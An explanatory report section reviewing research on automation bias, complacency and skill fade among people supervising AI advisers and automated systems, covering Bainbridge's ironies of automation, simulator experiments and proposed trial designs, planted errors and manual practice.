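The most consistent finding is that people perform worse with wrong advice than with no advice. This happened to pilots using the icing displays and to nurses who saw misleading predictions about intensive-care patients. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 5.3 when the AI was wrong. How reliable an adviser must be to do more good than harm depends on the setting, since it needs to be right only about half the time in those tasks but 83 per cent of the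 time in the icing simulator.

People who have already given their own answer also make too little use of good advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, they adopted correct advice that contradicted their answer about a third of the time, and the radiologists who read knee scans switched too rarely. In three experiments or datasets, results were better when people's choice was restricted than when they chose freely. The restrictions were a tiebreaker, a confidence rule and, in the wildfire game, a limited menu of actions. Only the wildfire game involved a running process.

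The other effects are less secure:

- **Who judges first.** The road scenes favour the AI and the bail predictions favour the person.
- **Showing the AI's confidence.** It helped pilots in the icing simulator but not the people in the transparency study.
- **Status or command displays.** The finding that wrong commands do more harm than wrong descriptions rests on 27 pilots.
- **AI advice in an alarm flood.** The lack of benefit comes from one scenario in one simulated plant.
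- **Choosing when to advise.** One large experiment found that it improves accuracy, and its participants were not professionals.

Most of these results also come from people who had only just started using the adviser. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

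## Can people still correct the machine after long use?

An operator who has seen an AI adviser get nearly everything right for 18 months may know where it tends to fail better than a student who started using it an hour ago. But she may also have stopped checking its advice, or lost the skill to check it, and then her right to override it doesn't protect anyone. Engineers worried about this long before AI advisers existed.

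### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants and cockpits where a computer ran the process and a person stood by to take over. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watches the machine, and takes over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent months watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner.
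3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People learn this by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.
4. The operator needs a current picture of the process too. In manual plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.
5. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

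The person with the least practice therefore has to take over in the hardest situations. If she fails, she may also become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure she had little control over. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise.

Watching the machine is no easier. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether they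 look acceptable.

An AI adviser avoids part of this problem, because the operator still turns the valve. But the adviser takes over the diagnosis and the choice of action. Bainbridge thought that someone who follows advice reacts more slowly than someone who works out the steps herself, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

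Her paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. Attention, hand skills and knowledge could decline at different rates, or not at all, so researchers have had to test them separately.

### Looking without seeing

Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following its wrong advice, or missing a problem it fails to report, when other evidence is available. The two overlap because someone who never looks at the other evidence will follow bad advice.

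*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the classic experiment. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without it.

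Whether the aid would do harm overall depends on how many events it announces. If students responded to every event it announced and to 59 per cent of the rest, they would match the unaided group once it announced about 93 per cent of events. If it announced fewer, they would do better with only the gauges.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether people make these mistakes because they don't check the aid's diagnoses. They used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students had to diagnose faults in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, order the right repair, and keep the cabin air within limits during the minute the repair took. Three groups had an aid for part of the session, and a fourth worked by hand throughout. The researchers told the students with aids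 that the diagnoses could be wrong and that they should check them.

The aids were right 18 times in a row. Then they misdiagnosed a fault.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Students who got the last fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |
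| No aid | – | 1 of 14 |

With 14 people in each group, the differences between the three aids are not meaningful, but the difference from the unaided group is large. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis.

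In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and the researchers asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six hadn't completed the checks. Four had looked at everything but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

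This is a problem for any plant that relies on records to show that its operators are supervising. Software can log that an operator opened the right four screens before approving a recommendation even if she took nothing in.

The second experiment also varied how long the aid had worked well. Among students who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. A longer run of good advice therefore didn't make the students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, at least over two hours, but months of good advice could have a different effect.

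### Does more automation make failures worse?

At the end of the first experiment, all the students went back to working by hand. Those whose aid had only diagnosed or advised kept the oxygen within limits better than at the start, presumably because they had practised. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start, although their ability to diagnose faults hadn't declined.

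That result fits a more general pattern, which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing the action as well as analysing the data, or when it does more within a stage. With more automation, people performed better in routine work and had a lower workload. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and they also had a poorer grasp of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The problems were most likely when the machine selected the action as well as analysing information.

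An AI adviser that predicts a reactor's temperature is on the safer side of that line, while one that recommends cutting the feed by 5 per cent is over it. Crossing the line may still be worthwhile. If recommendations gain 1 unit in each routine case and lose an extra 50 units each time the adviser is wrong, the gains exceed the losses as long as it is wrong in fewer than 1 in 51 cases.

Most of those experiments used simple tasks and people with little experience of them. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure-relief system with four degrees of software automation, the lowest being none. During the test one relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice and close a second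 valve to block it. More automation didn't make crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, whereas the lumberjack effect would have reduced it.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that a valve had failed and the software hadn't. An aid that keeps working could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns an aid that stops working or gives wrong advice. They made four other criticisms:

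- The awareness test asked operators which measurements were important. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- There were only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference.
- The crews themselves reported more of the problems associated with being out of the loop when automation was higher.

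In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They acknowledged that the study may have been rather weak at detecting differences in response time and performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis was much more sensitive and again showed no effect on either measure. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already doubted that existing human performance data could guide the design of complex workplaces.

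The extra data largely deal with the complaint about numbers. The first criticism is harder to answer, although it distinguishes too sharply between software and equipment. Automation in service often goes wrong because something it depends on fails, as MCAS did when a sensor gave false readings. But MCAS then acted on those readings, and the nuclear crews' software did nothing comparable. Their study shows that more automation needn't stop professionals from handling a fault in the plant. It doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong recommendation, which matters more for an AI adviser.

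A 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman comes closer. Twenty experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, they did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than without it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

Professionals may be less vulnerable than students because they know the plant, work in teams, and have often seen equipment fail. If so, their advantage comes from experience, which Bainbridge worried the next generation might lack. Studying crews that learned their trade with little automation can't show how crews that have always had an adviser would perform.

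### Evidence that skills fade

The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors, who were experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

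The drop is probably too large to be chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could be responsible. The patients were different, and critics pointed out that the clinics had also become much busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may miss more.

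Even if the AI was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may have lost only a habit. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search the screen less carefully on days without boxes. A reminder might be enough to fix that, while a lost skill would require retraining. Wang and Baiocchi, who cite the study, describe the evidence that AI causes people to lose skills as "nascent".

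Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Hand-flying held up less well in a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach. Recent practice mattered more than years of experience, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, tended to fly less precisely than short-haul pilots.

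Casner's pilots kept their hand skills better than their thinking skills, whereas the students with the most automated life-support aid got worse at controlling the oxygen but not at diagnosis. In both cases people kept the skills they had practised. The pilots had flown by hand for years but had let the computer do much of the navigating. The students had only just learned to control the system, so the skill was not yet a firm habit, but they kept checking diagnoses throughout. An operator with an AI adviser still moves the valves but stops diagnosing faults, so she is most likely to lose the skill she needs to spot a bad recommendation.

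### Why short trials can mislead

A one-day trial can't detect any of this, and a longer one can still give the wrong result. Suppose that after six months a plant could test four kinds of operator on the same 100 faults.

| Adviser during the past six months | Adviser today | Faults diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80 |
| No | Yes, for the first time | 90 |
| Yes | Yes | 84 |
| Yes | No, because the plant has just removed it | 72 |

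Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that correspond to comparisons between these rows. The immediate effect is what the adviser does for someone who has never used it, here 90 − 80 = +10. The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used it for a long time, 84 − 90 = −6. Together they make the overall effect:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 6 = +4

The skilling effect is the performance of people who have just lost the adviser minus that of people who never had it, here 72 − 80 = −8. A negative figure means that using the adviser has made people worse at working without it.

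A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect and show a gain of 10 correct diagnoses, more than twice the lasting benefit. A common alternative runs for months and shows the adviser on a random half of each operator's cases, so the same people supply both sides of the comparison. If half the exposure causes half the change, they diagnose 87 faults correctly with the adviser and 76 without it. This gain of 11 also overstates the lasting benefit, because using the adviser has already made the operators worse at diagnosing faults without it.

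Operators can also get better at using an adviser over time. An operator may learn that it misreads the plant after every restart, and so get more from it in the sixth month than in the first. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that if an adviser does harm at first and helps later, people should get through the early period in training. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, they suggest that people may need refresher courses, or advice only on the cases where it is most likely to be useful. They also recommend interviews, because the figures alone don't show whether people have begun to follow all the advice or ignore all of it.

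Their proposed trial, a "stepped double wedge", randomly assigns people to four kinds of schedule. Some always have the adviser and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In any month after the first, the trial contains people in all four rows of the table. Researchers can measure the adviser's immediate effect on people who get it in month four, for example, and see what has happened to the skill of people who lose it that month.

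The design requires more people than a simple comparison, because each schedule needs at least one person. A trial with six monthly periods has 12 schedules, and one person on each would give very imprecise results. The design also assumes that the software stays the same throughout and that one person's adviser doesn't affect another person's decisions. The second assumption would fail in a control room, where operators talk to each other all day, so a company would have to assign whole crews or sites to each schedule. Few companies have enough crews or sites, so an industry or its regulator would need to run the trial.

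Losing skill isn't always a reason to reject an adviser. In the example, operators who use one still do better than operators who never have one, unless it is out of service for more than a third of the time. But that calculation treats all faults as equal. If whatever disables the adviser also tends to cause the worst faults, as a power failure or a cyberattack might, operators will have to handle those faults without it, using skills that have weakened.

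### Planted errors

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason to be less worried. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Both groups had received the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so the students who saw it fail early seem to have learned something from the experience that they hadn't learned from the warning.

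Trust fell after the first error and took about 15 to 20 correct diagnoses to recover most of the way. Students who had seen an early failure kept checking as their trust returned, examining 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. An operator who is willing to use the adviser but still looks at the gauges is close to ideal. How long the habit of checking lasts is unknown, because the session took only two hours.

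If an operator in a working plant accepted a planted recommendation, the control system would have to block it. Airports already run similar tests, in which software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards alerts the screener that it was a test. A reactor may not be able to wait for a test to finish as a bag can, and an operator used to tests might mistake a real emergency for one. Most planted errors are safer in a simulator, though people there expect trouble and probably check more than they do on an ordinary night shift.

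Planted errors can also show whether an operator's judgment is slipping, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose a plant gives each operator one a month and investigates anyone who catches eight or fewer of the twelve in a year. An operator who still catches 90 per cent of errors would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being investigated, but the plant would miss about half of the operators who had slipped to 70 per cent. Pooling results across a crew or planting errors more often would work better.

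### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of this in 1996. People in a flight simulation supervised an automated engine system while doing other tasks. Those who briefly took over the engine task caught more of the system's failures after handing it back to the computer. A short period of manual work therefore seems to restore attention as well as skill.

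Operators can practise deciding without an AI adviser if the plant hides the AI's recommendation on some decisions, but when the adviser is good, they will make more mistakes on those decisions. If an operator makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 95 per cent right with advice and 85 per cent without it, hiding the advice on 50 of them leads to about five extra mistakes. The plant can limit the damage by choosing cases where there is time to reverse a mistake. It can also ask the operator to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, which gives her practice on every case without withholding advice. But Noti and Chen's results suggest that her diagnoses would drift towards the AI's if she always saw its answer afterwards, so some cases with no advice are probably still necessary.

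Simulators can teach general strategies for unfamiliar faults, but they can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge also pointed out that it is odd to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to work out what to do when the procedures don't cover the situation. An adviser that lists the recovery steps could make this problem worse, unless training also includes faults for which its steps are wrong.

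Practice helps less when operators have very little time to respond. Bainbridge thought well-rehearsed manual responses could give operators time to think when a failure develops over minutes. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.
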